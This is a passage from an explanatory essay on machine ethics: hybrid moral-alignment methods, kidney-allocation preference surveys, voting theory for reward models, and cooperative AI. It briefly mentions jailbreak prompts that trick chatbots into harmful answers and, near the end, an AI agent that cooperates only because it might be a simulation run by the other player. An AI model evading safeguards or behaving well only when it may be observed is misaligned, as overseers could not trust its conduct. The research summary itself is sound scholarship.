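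Each source of error calls for a different remedy. If people reject a patient out of ignorance, because they overestimate the danger of skin cancer in remission, the designers can tell them the facts and ask again. If people's answers change with the wording, they may be confused, and someone has to find out which answer they stand by on reflection. Bias is the hardest to correct by asking again, because people may not notice it in themselves, but the designers can find it in a model of people's choices and remove it from the model.

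Suppose a program studies a woman's choices between kidney patients and finds that they fit a simple score. She gives a patient 3 points for every ten years that a transplant would add to their life, 1 point for each year they have waited, and 2 points if they are of her own race. She says that race should not count. Two patients would each gain ten years:

| Patient | Years waited | Her race? | Score as learned | Score without race |
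|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 5 |
| B | 3 | No | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 | 6 |

A purely bottom-up machine would copy her and choose patient A. The corrected machine chooses B, as she would have if she had lived up to her own standards. Unlike combining many people's views, this correction works even if everyone in the group has the same bias, as long as they agree that it is a bias.

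The method still depends on distinguishing bias from principle. Someone who favors younger patients may think age discrimination is wrong but be unable to help it, or may sincerely believe that the young deserve a chance to grow old. The choices look the same in both cases, so the designers have to ask people for their reasons. People also may not know whether they are biased. Some racial bias may survive through features that stand in for race, such as a patient's address.

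The more designers correct the views of the people they survey, the less they can claim to be following those views. Telling people one medical fact before they answer is uncontroversial, but a model of what they would think if they knew everything and reasoned perfectly would be largely the designers' invention.

### Delphi and moral rewards

Delphi, a larger experiment released in 2021 by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, relied instead on learned judgments, with hardly any explicit principles. It is a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. It handled some exceptions well without specific rules for them. For example, it classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

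Delphi also picked up social biases and learned little about moral views outside the United States. Awad and colleagues took the experiment as evidence that machines need explicit moral instruction. Delphi's creators moved in the same direction in the 2025 journal version, which drew on the philosopher John Rawls's view that moral theory should work from people's considered judgments to general principles and back. They tested a hybrid of Delphi and explicit principles and concluded that such combinations were a promising way to make moral reasoning more reliable.

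Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi made the general case for hybrids in a 2023 manifesto, *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*. They place existing methods on a scale from hand-written rules to learning without any stated principle, and find that popular methods cluster at the two ends. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, is at the learning end. They argue that a system closer to the middle could adapt to new situations while people could still understand and control it.

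One method is to write a moral principle as a reward and let the system learn how to act on it. Researchers have tried this in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate, but if one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player facing a cooperator would defect to get 4 points instead of 3. A utilitarian reward counts both players' points, so cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 4. A deontological reward instead penalizes a player for defecting against someone who cooperated in the last round.

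*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) used such rewards to train a small language model. The training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. Like the Duke team's work on betrayal, the deontological reward depends on what the other player did first, but it is much cruder because it is based only on the last move and doesn't account for what the other player risked.

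Unlike the IBM systems, which learn an unwritten limit from behavior, Tennant and her colleagues' machine learns its behavior from a principle they write down. A written principle is easier to inspect and dispute, but this approach only works for principles that can be expressed as a formula.

### What AI companies write down

Companies have avoided that restriction by using language models, which can work with principles written in ordinary prose. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. It then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgments provide the reward for further training. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", from 2024, teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

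These are hybrids on a far larger scale than anything the 2015 grantees built. They grew out of research on language models, which barely featured in the 2015 round. No published source traces them, Delphi, or the work of Tennant and her colleagues to the FLI projects.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains values and relies on the model's judgment to apply them, but it also lists a few things the model must never do, such as helping someone make biological weapons capable of mass casualties. This division is very close to the Padua team's distinction between soft and hard constraints.

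In the Padua plan, a machine could break a hard constraint only by misjudging what kind of action it was taking. But a hard constraint in a constitution affects a model through training, and the trained model can still break it. Companies therefore add separate filters to block dangerous requests and answers, much like the comparison system with exact rules in the film experiment.

### Who chooses the principles and the weights

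Supporters of hybrids can point to several practical advantages. Noothigattu and colleagues note that people may be good at showing a machine what not to do without being good at the task itself, and that demonstrations may sometimes be too costly or dangerous to collect. The machine can learn how to do the task by itself. Written principles also give a system something to cite when it justifies a decision. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a system trained only on human feedback can say only that the decision maximized its reward.

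But someone has to choose the written principles. In the film experiment, the researchers invented the table of forbidden genres, and in the kidney study, Freedman and colleagues decided that no preference between patients could justify saving fewer people. Most readers will agree with the second choice, but the survey participants did not make it. Companies also write their own constitutions, although outsiders can read and criticize the published ones. Learning does not remove this problem, because someone also chooses whose judgments or behavior the machine learns from.

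The weight is easier to overlook. A parent who marks films as unsuitable never sees σ, but the designer's choice of σ determines whether the parent's limits hold. In the Pac-Man experiment, a change of less than 0.01 in λ separated a player that ate as many ghosts as it could from one that ate almost none. Setting either number is a moral judgment about how much reward justifies a violation, even though both look like technical settings.

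Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a machine might also learn the weight from demonstrations. The designer would then not have to choose it, but this approach assumes a single weight is right for every situation. A ranking of values has a similar weakness. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward and satisfies the values strictly in order of importance. This gives the machine a clearer moral standard than the IBM player had, but no fixed ranking of promises and welfare is always right. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, while other promises can matter more than other people's welfare.

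People judge how much each consideration matters in the case at hand, and a large language model may learn to do something similar from its constitution and training. The drawback is that people can no longer look up how much weight each consideration gets. Anyone who disagrees with an IBM system's balance between rewards and limits can find the number and change it. With a language model, they have to infer the balance from its behavior across many cases, and a new case may still surprise them.

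## Tests of whether people's moral judgments can be learned, 2018–2026

The Duke team wanted a machine's moral weights to come from people's choices rather than from a designer. This works only if those choices reflect fairly firm, simple priorities. The Bradley-Terry model, which turned survey answers into scores for kidney patients, assumes that one score per patient explains how often people choose that patient over any other. From 2020 on, members of the team and their collaborators tested such assumptions, mostly by asking more questions about kidney patients. The Templeton World Charity Foundation helped fund the first study, and OpenAI and Duke supported three later ones.

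### People who would rather flip a coin

The survey behind the kidney scores required participants to choose one patient from every pair. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues studied what happens when people may decline to choose. They showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups of about 60 people each. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could flip a coin instead and did so in 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

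When people had to choose between two patients, the more popular patient in each pair got 83% of the votes. In another group, where people could flip a coin instead, that patient got 77% if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if the flips were left out. A statistical test rejected both ways of counting as equivalent to forcing a choice, but it probably overstated the certainty because it treated all the answers as independent when each person had given 15 of them. The half-vote result conflicts with an assumption researchers often make, that people are indecisive only when two options seem about equally good. If that were so, people who would have flipped a coin should split evenly when they have to choose, and counting flips as half votes should give the same result as forcing a choice.

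For one pair of patients, 54 people in the group forced to choose picked the first patient and 6 picked the second, so a Bradley-Terry model of this pair alone would give the first patient nine times the second one's score. In the group that could also flip a coin, 35 of 62 people did so, 22 chose the first patient and 5 chose the second. An algorithm that uses the scores to break ties would still pick the first patient every time.

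McElfresh and colleagues saw a possible source of bias in making people choose between patients. If two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four, people who must choose overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker, even though most would rather flip a coin.

In a second study, two new groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients. McElfresh and colleagues wrote formulas for several possible causes of indecision, such as the patients being too similar, both being very deserving, or neither being better in every respect. They fitted each formula to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the "too similar" formula was the best fit for 29 and the "both deserving" formula for 22. The standard logit model, which is essentially Bradley-Terry with scores built from a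 patient's features, was the best fit for only 5.

The improvement was modest, however. In the forced group, the best indecision formulas gave the typical participant's new choices a probability of about 63%, compared with 58% for the standard model. Because no single cause of indecision fit everyone, a researcher cannot tell from a coin flip what the participant thought of the two patients.

Dickerson and colleagues found that language models, by contrast, rarely expressed indecision about which of two patients should get a kidney, whether the extra option was a coin flip or a statement that both patients deserved it, that neither did, or that they were too similar. The researchers took this to suggest a systematic bias toward definite judgments, even when the task allows a model to abstain. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use language models in place of survey participants.

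### Features that count both for and against a patient

A model also needs the right list of features, and the list for the kidney method came from an open-ended survey. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) used an open-ended survey to list features for allocating ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, then checked the answers with a second survey.

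In June 2020, researchers asked 525 UK residents which features of a patient should and shouldn't count in deciding who gets a ventilator when there are too few. Age was the feature people most often said should count (81%), though the instructions had mentioned it as an example, and 19% said it should not count. Only 3% mentioned pregnancy. Later that year, 505 other people rated 30 features on a scale from −3 (strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favor). In this second survey, 86% said pregnancy should count in a patient's favor, more than for almost any other feature. A machine that used only the most common answers to the first survey would not have taken pregnancy into account.

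People also disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against a patient. A low chance of survival counted against a patient for 51% of participants and in the patient's favor for 28%, perhaps because the second group saw such a patient as worse off. The average rating was −0.21, not significantly different from neutral after Chan and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. A model fitted to everyone's choices together might therefore give the feature very little weight, although about four in five people thought it mattered.

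Participants on average thought that being older should count slightly in a patient's favor (+0.47), whereas in the earlier kidney survey most people chose the younger of two patients who were otherwise alike. The two surveys used different treatments, countries and types of question, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But the difference makes it hard to believe that people's morality contains a single weight for age that a survey could measure.

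### The same case on different days

All these surveys asked each question once, so they couldn't show whether people would give the same answers again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition less noticeable. Three of these pairs were meant to be easy and three controversial.

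The first study had usable data from 19 participants and the second from 52. In the second, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time in the easy cases, but only 86% to 88% of the time in the controversial ones. Five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

In one controversial case, patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. Participants chose A 53% of the time, and on average each gave their usual answer 86% of the time.

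Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In this case, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found was that some cases were close calls. They estimated how much weight each participant put on each feature, and people changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. (The estimates came partly from the repeated answers themselves, so some connection was to be expected.)

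The samples were small, and many people dropped out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a much larger study, in which 1,227 people passed all the attention checks. The study had five sessions and described patients by eight features, including violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Again, participants answered some repeated scenarios more consistently than others.

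Decisions about kidneys may not be typical of moral choices, but Boerstler and colleagues cite similar evidence from dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. In that research, by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds. Such instability matters for the Moral Machine, a well-known survey that asks whom a driverless car should spare, because other researchers have trained models on its answers. Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton objected that combining people's answers in this way can let the majority outweigh minorities. Instability is a separate problem because it affects each person's answers before they are combined.

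### How instability limits accuracy

Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a case 85% of the time and the opposite answer the other 15%, with no pattern. However much data it has, the best a model can do is predict her usual answer every time, which will be right 85% of the time.

A survey that asks her only once will predict her next answer less accurately, because it may record an answer she doesn't usually give. The two answers will match only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

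This limit applies only to the cases where she wavers, and it assumes that the model's only input is the case. If she chose patient A throughout the first week and patient B throughout the second, her stability would be 50%, but a model that also used the date could predict nearly every answer. How one should build the model therefore depends heavily on whether a changed answer is noise or a change of mind.

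The Bradley-Terry model predicts probabilities, so inconsistent answers alone don't count against it. If a person chooses one patient over another 85% of the time, the model gives the two patients scores in a ratio of about 5.7 to 1. It also predicts that people will change their answers more often when the scores are close, which is what Boerstler and colleagues found. A bigger problem for the model would be scores that changed from one day to the next.

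To test for this, they trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, using a method called random forests, they got these results:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of an imaginary person who always follows the same rules | 88.6% |
| Two sessions of the same real person | 79.6% |
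| Two different people | 73.4% |

People agreed with themselves only about 6 percentage points more than with strangers. Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between the real and the imaginary person as evidence that people change how they decide. But the imaginary person never answered at random, and someone with fixed priorities who sometimes wavered would also score below 88.6%. The comparison therefore can't separate changing priorities from noise. A better benchmark would be an imaginary person who wavers about as much as real people do.

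How closely a machine should match people's answers depends on why those answers vary. If the woman's unusual answers are slips, a machine that always gives her usual answer does better than she does by her own standards. If she is nearly indifferent, the machine turns a slight leaning into a fixed rule, and the patients it disfavors lose every time. Boerstler and colleagues similarly point out that patients care which of them is chosen even when the decision-maker does not.

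### Rules that a single score cannot capture

In 2024, Keswani and colleagues found signs that some people have consistent rules that a scoring model still gets wrong. They interviewed 20 people in the US about who should get a kidney. They asked each person to imagine being on a hospital committee, discussed which features mattered, and then went through three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from cases in which Boerstler's participants had often changed their answers.

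In one case, participants chose between 10 years of life for patient A and 20 years for patient B. One participant chose B because of the extra years. Another chose A because A had waited longer. A third chose A because ten years could let a parent see a child grow up, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would have recorded the last two as agreeing, although they would probably disagree about a patient who had waited a long time and had no children.

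Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that weren't simple sums of the features. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether the patient had one or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two thought dependents mattered only if the patient or the children were young. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Most liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but they could say only which weights were larger.

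A linear model, which adds up a fixed number of points for each feature, can't represent such rules exactly. The original kidney method was more flexible because it gave each complete profile its own score. But there are rules that no set of scores can represent. For example, several participants ignored small differences, and one said that life expectancy came first but that the number of dependents would decide if life expectancy was close.

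Suppose someone always favors the patient who would gain more years of life, unless the difference is less than five years, in which case the longer wait decides. Here are three invented patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 |
| Y | 13 | 4 |
| Z | 16 | 2 |

This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z, because the differences in life gained are small and the first patient in each pair has waited longer. But the person chooses Z over X, because six extra years is a large difference. No set of scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so a model that always picks the higher score will get at least one of the three choices wrong. Asking again would not help, because the person would give the same answers each time.

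In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), Flanigan and Si, who were not part of the Duke team, point out a further problem, which is that some moral priorities are about the whole pattern of decisions. Someone might be willing to favor the younger patient in a single pair but think it wrong if older patients hardly ever got a kidney. A model could correctly predict all of this person's honest answers about pairs, but the resulting system would still do something they object to. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of pairwise answers can reveal that a person holds certain priorities of this kind.

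### Choosing the questions

Surveys are tiring and expensive, so many researchers use active learning, in which a program uses the answers so far to pick the most informative next question, usually one whose answer is hard to predict. This is a problem for moral choices, because people waver on the same close calls that are hard to predict.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested the method on simulated people, 50 for each setting, who answered up to 50 questions. They compared two kinds of active learning with asking random questions:

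- If people had fixed priorities but made noisy choices, the better of the two active methods still learned faster than random questions did.
- If people's priorities themselves varied from question to question, active learning usually had no advantage.
- If people changed their priorities early on and there were only five features, the better method recovered quickly. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it could do worse than random questions, because it had chosen its questions on the basis of answers that no longer applied.
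- If people used a very different kind of rule from the one the program assumed, such as a decision tree instead of a weighted sum, the two approaches did about equally well.

So active learning helps with the kind of noise that the Bradley-Terry model allows for, and much less with the other problems. The simulations can't show which kind of noise is in real people's judgments. Keswani and colleagues recommended using active learning cautiously, and only after finding out how much people's judgments are likely to vary in the domain.

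### What the researchers recommend

The simplest response is to ask more often. If the woman who wavers 15% of the time answers the same question on three separate days, the majority of her answers will match her usual one about 94% of the time, compared with 85% for a single answer. This gives a better idea of her general view, though her next answer is no easier to predict. Boerstler and colleagues support repeated questioning for grave matters such as kidney allocation. They consider one session enough if people's preferences are very clear or if 80% to 90% stability is acceptable.

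Surveys can also let people decline to choose, as McElfresh and colleagues urge. Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to answer even when torn, for example by flipping a coin or favoring whoever was most like themselves. The weights learned from these answers were noticeably wrong. Choices based on them were nearly as good as possible on average, but in the worst case they lost between 17% and 39% of the value at stake. When the simulated people could report indecision, the program generally learned their weights faster, even compared with ideal forced answers. It made little difference whether they gave a reason for their indecision. These results may be too optimistic for real surveys, because the simulated people's indecision exactly matched the program's assumptions, while McElfresh's participants were undecided for several different reasons.

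Richer models are a natural response to the interviews. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining if-then rules with points, and fitting a separate model to each person. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) also draws on psychologists' research into people's simple rules of thumb. But a flexible model needs many answers from each person. McElfresh and colleagues tried a small neural network with 20 answers per person. It fit those answers almost perfectly, but for the typical participant who had the option of flipping a coin, it predicted new answers slightly less accurately than random guessing. Keswani and colleagues also doubt that people would trust even an accurate neural network with such decisions, because it doesn't reason as people do.

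They put more hope in deliberation, because a survey records only the final choice, whereas a conversation can bring out thresholds, doubts and missing information. Since interviews are expensive, they propose adding short discussions to surveys. They also suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. This seems sensible, but nobody in these studies tested whether people's answers become more stable after a discussion. Discussion may make answers less stable at first, as it did for the four people who changed their minds. Those changes could well be improvements, but a measure of stability would count them as errors.

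The last option is to leave such decisions to people. Of the 20 people interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight, and several said a human should make the final decision. The researchers present most of their findings as reasons to build better methods, and they don't call for giving up on learned moral judgments. Leaving decisions to people wouldn't avoid the problem of instability either. A doctor might decide similar close cases differently on different days, and nobody would notice without asking the doctor the same questions repeatedly. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments of doctors and kidney patients might be more or less stable than those of the people they recruited online, who had nothing at stake.

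## From moral AI to voting theory for language models, 2019–2026

Even a perfect model of one person's moral judgments would not settle what a machine should do when people disagree. In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues at Duke briefly suggested that models of several people's values could vote on each decision. This idea has lasted better in alignment research than any other in their paper, because companies now train language models on the judgments of many people. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) still cites the Duke paper.

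The Duke team was early, but its work probably did not cause the later research, most of which responded to language models. Nine other papers connecting voting theory with training from human feedback became public between September 2023 and May 2024, while Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) were writing *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

### One score for many raters

A language model that has only learned to continue text from the internet may produce repetitive or harmful responses. To turn it into an assistant, companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback:

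1. The model writes at least two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a score. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the Duke team used for kidney patients.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its original behavior.

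The last step can magnify small differences in score. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and their scores differ by 0.5. In theory, at one penalty strength, the higher-scoring response becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the other, and with a penalty one-tenth as strong, it becomes about 148 times as likely.

The reward model normally gets no information about who made each choice. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a single right answer. That is reasonable if they are checking arithmetic, but not if they have different values. In that case, fitting the scores means weighing the raters' preferences against each other, which amounts to using a voting rule even if the developers never chose one.

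Suppose five raters rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. Three of them choose the order A, B, C, and the other two choose B, C, A.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 5–0 |

A beats each of its rivals by a majority, but in total A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2. If raters compare every pair equally often and each response can have any score, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by their total wins, so B comes first. With B's score set to 1, A gets 0.74 and C gets 0.21. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, although only two of the five did.

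Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. B may be a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last, while two people rank A last. The Borda count tends to favor options that most people find acceptable, though critics say this rewards blandness.

C's influence is harder to defend. Without C, A would beat B 3–2, but adding C makes B win. Every rater ranks B and C either both above A or both below it, as they might if C were a clumsy paraphrase of B. Voting theorists call such options clones. They are common here because a language model often phrases the same answer in many ways.

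Developers can also change the winner without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. This changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. In the example, A would then win both of its comparisons and come first.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

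Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Borda result holds even when choices depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the reward model is not given, such as a rater's identity or instructions.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on their feedback, so it mentions the grant less often.

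In an example with invented numbers, information about the grant leaves 80% of students 1 point worse off and the other 20% 20 points better off. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out, because comparisons don't record how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, no amount of such data is enough to rank responses by average benefit in every case. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, since it might favor the people with the most extreme views.

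Their partial remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response, with a wide range suggesting hidden context. They tested it on Anthropic data in which raters had judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. When the researchers used a score near the bottom of each range, the better of their two versions reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

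The result is useful, but the tests covered only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The method also might not help the low-income students, because a score from the bottom of the range reflects the people who benefit least from a response, and here those are the students who don't need the grant.

### The 2024 position paper

In December 2023, researchers met in Berkeley for a workshop on social choice and AI safety. Twelve people then wrote a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). They included Stuart Russell, another of the 2015 grantees. Their main recommendation was that developers should decide openly how to combine people's feedback. This raises several questions:

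- Who should give feedback? Ideally everyone the system affects would have a say, but developers have mostly recruited online workers. They could instead choose a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives.
- What form should it take? Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically is easy and produces usable data, but it reveals nothing about values. Written comments are informative but harder to use, so a language model might convert them into ratings.
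- How should developers combine it? Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

The paper illustrates the last point with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12–11. A third rule, ranked pairs, is based on the majority's choice between each pair, and here the majorities run in a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The narrowest victory, A's over B, is dropped, so B wins.

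No voting rule avoids every such difficulty. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule must make one person a dictator if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest where developers could use a voting rule, but don't recommend a particular one. In their simplest proposal, a group of raters ranks the responses to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In a more ambitious version, a program learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response. Developers could then simulate a representative population and combine its ratings. The simulated people could also vote each time someone uses the chatbot. On a controversial question,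 the chatbot could list several winning answers instead of one.

The simulated votes would be only as good as the predictions behind them, and the kidney studies give reasons to be cautious about such predictions. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether designers should correct for effects such as indecision, and whether someone could abuse these corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

They also suggest that ethical principles could be the voters, and point to the Padua team's 2016 plan as a related idea. For example, honesty and kindness might each rank a chatbot's possible responses. People could choose the principles in an earlier vote.

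### When a unanimous preference loses

In the example with A, B and C, each response could have any score. A real reward model has to calculate its scores from features of the responses, so that it can also score responses nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They tested the usual methods against two standard requirements:

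- If every rater prefers one response to another, it should get the higher score.
- If the majority's choices on all pairs form a consistent ranking that the model can express, the model should produce that ranking.

They proved that Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar methods can violate both. A small invented example shows how. The features are a response's length and warmth, measured relative to response R:

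| Response | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Three raters like long responses but care three times as much about warmth. The other two care only about brevity. All five prefer response S, which is 0.005 warmer and 0.01 shorter, to response R. For the first three, the extra warmth (3 × 0.005 = 0.015) outweighs the lost length (0.01), and the other two prefer the shorter response. But if all five compare every pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model weights length at about 0.19 and warmth at about 0.13, so S scores about 0.001 less than R.

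This happens because one pair of weights has to fit every comparison. The raters disagree about P and Q, which both differ much more from R and S than R and S differ from each other. The compromise that best fits those larger differences weights length too heavily to rank R and S correctly.

The error in this example is tiny, and the proof by Ge and colleagues also relies on nearly identical responses. The proof contains a wrong value, which other researchers have found easy to correct. It shows that such failures can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* by Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) gives some evidence that violations occur in practice. On a real dataset that recorded each rater's choices, the paper's method violated the two requirements 16.12% less often in total than a standard weighted-sum model.

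Ge and colleagues' solution ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. It allows only rankings that the reward model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It meets both requirements, and in the example with A, B and C it puts A first. They present this as a theoretical result and don't claim that it would produce better chatbots.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimous preferences can still lose under more flexible reward models, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

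Their voters are principles, such as being helpful and avoiding toxicity. Violating unanimity would mean scoring a response above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. The problem matters more here because a handful of principles will all agree far more often than thousands of people will. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the training data instead of the model. They proved that for weighted sums, under idealized conditions, unanimous preferences always win if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size, although the majority requirement can still fail.

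Commercial reward models are usually much larger networks that also learn their own features. It is therefore unclear how often they have this problem.

### Unlimited options, dishonest raters and mistaken majorities

Voting rules normally assume a fixed list of options, but a chatbot can write an unlimited number of responses. Developers can use reward models and simulated voters to evaluate responses that nobody has rated, although a reward model that generalizes this way can lose the guarantees that the voting rule would otherwise provide. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, or clones, but developers still have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as clones.

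A voting rule can also give each option a probability instead of choosing a single winner. With the 23 voters, a rule called maximal lotteries would choose B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. No other choice, random or not, would get more votes on average than this mixture in a head-to-head vote. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. It trains a model to write responses that people prefer to those of rival versions of the model, without first giving each response a score.

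Halpern and colleagues evaluate each method by the ratio of the highest possible average benefit to the benefit the method achieves in the worst case. A lower ratio is better. When raters reliably choose whatever benefits them more, the ratio for standard training is at least about twice that for Nash learning. No method that uses the same anonymous comparisons can do much better than Nash learning. Some users may dislike getting different answers to the same question, but Conitzer and colleagues argue that always giving the same answer to a controversial question could be unfair.

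Raters may also be dishonest. In the example with A, B and C, the three people who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. A would then come first with 6 wins, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. Under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes benefit from misreporting their preferences.

For some kinds of feedback, certain voting rules give raters less reason to lie. Suppose one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but the first rater can lower it to 4 by giving a 0. The median is 6 either way, so the first rater gains nothing by lying. However, the median also ignores how strongly that rater dislikes the response.

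A third objection is that the majority may be wrong. Conitzer and colleagues reply that a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important, and they cite a large literature on using votes to settle factual questions. Their argument is more convincing for facts than for values, and it does not help people whose needs differ from the majority's. When the only choice is whether to mention the Pell Grant, any rule that follows the majority will leave it out, even if the rule meets both of Ge and colleagues' requirements.

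Low-income students would need a different remedy. Developers could ask how much the information matters to each person, or build a chatbot that adapts to a student's circumstances. Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving different groups their own AI systems. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might come into conflict.

### Cooperation between AI agents

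Conitzer now works on this last problem at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab started with $3.5 million from two funders, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), he and Caspar Oesterheld argue that it may not be enough to make each AI system pursue almost exactly what people want.

In their example, two AI agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is this quality plus a small bonus, which is 4 for the agent with the lower level, or 2 each if they choose the same level. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but if one drops to 6, it gets 10. The other then has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only stable outcome is that both choose 0 and get 2 each, although both care mainly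 about quality. With more quality levels, the outcome is just as bad even if the bonus is arbitrarily small relative to the range of quality.

AI agents may have ways to cooperate that people lack. Conitzer and Oesterheld ask what an agent should do when it faces a copy of itself, or when two agents can read each other's code. One simple program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, and neither side can gain by switching programs.

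Simulation could also change the trust game, which the Duke team used to study betrayal. An AI agent that has just received $30 as player 2 might realize that it could be a simulation, run by player 1 to find out whether it would return any money. It then has a selfish reason to return some, because the real player 1 will give money only if the simulation returns some. By contrast, in Conitzer's 2008 solution concept, player 2 returned money for a moral reason.

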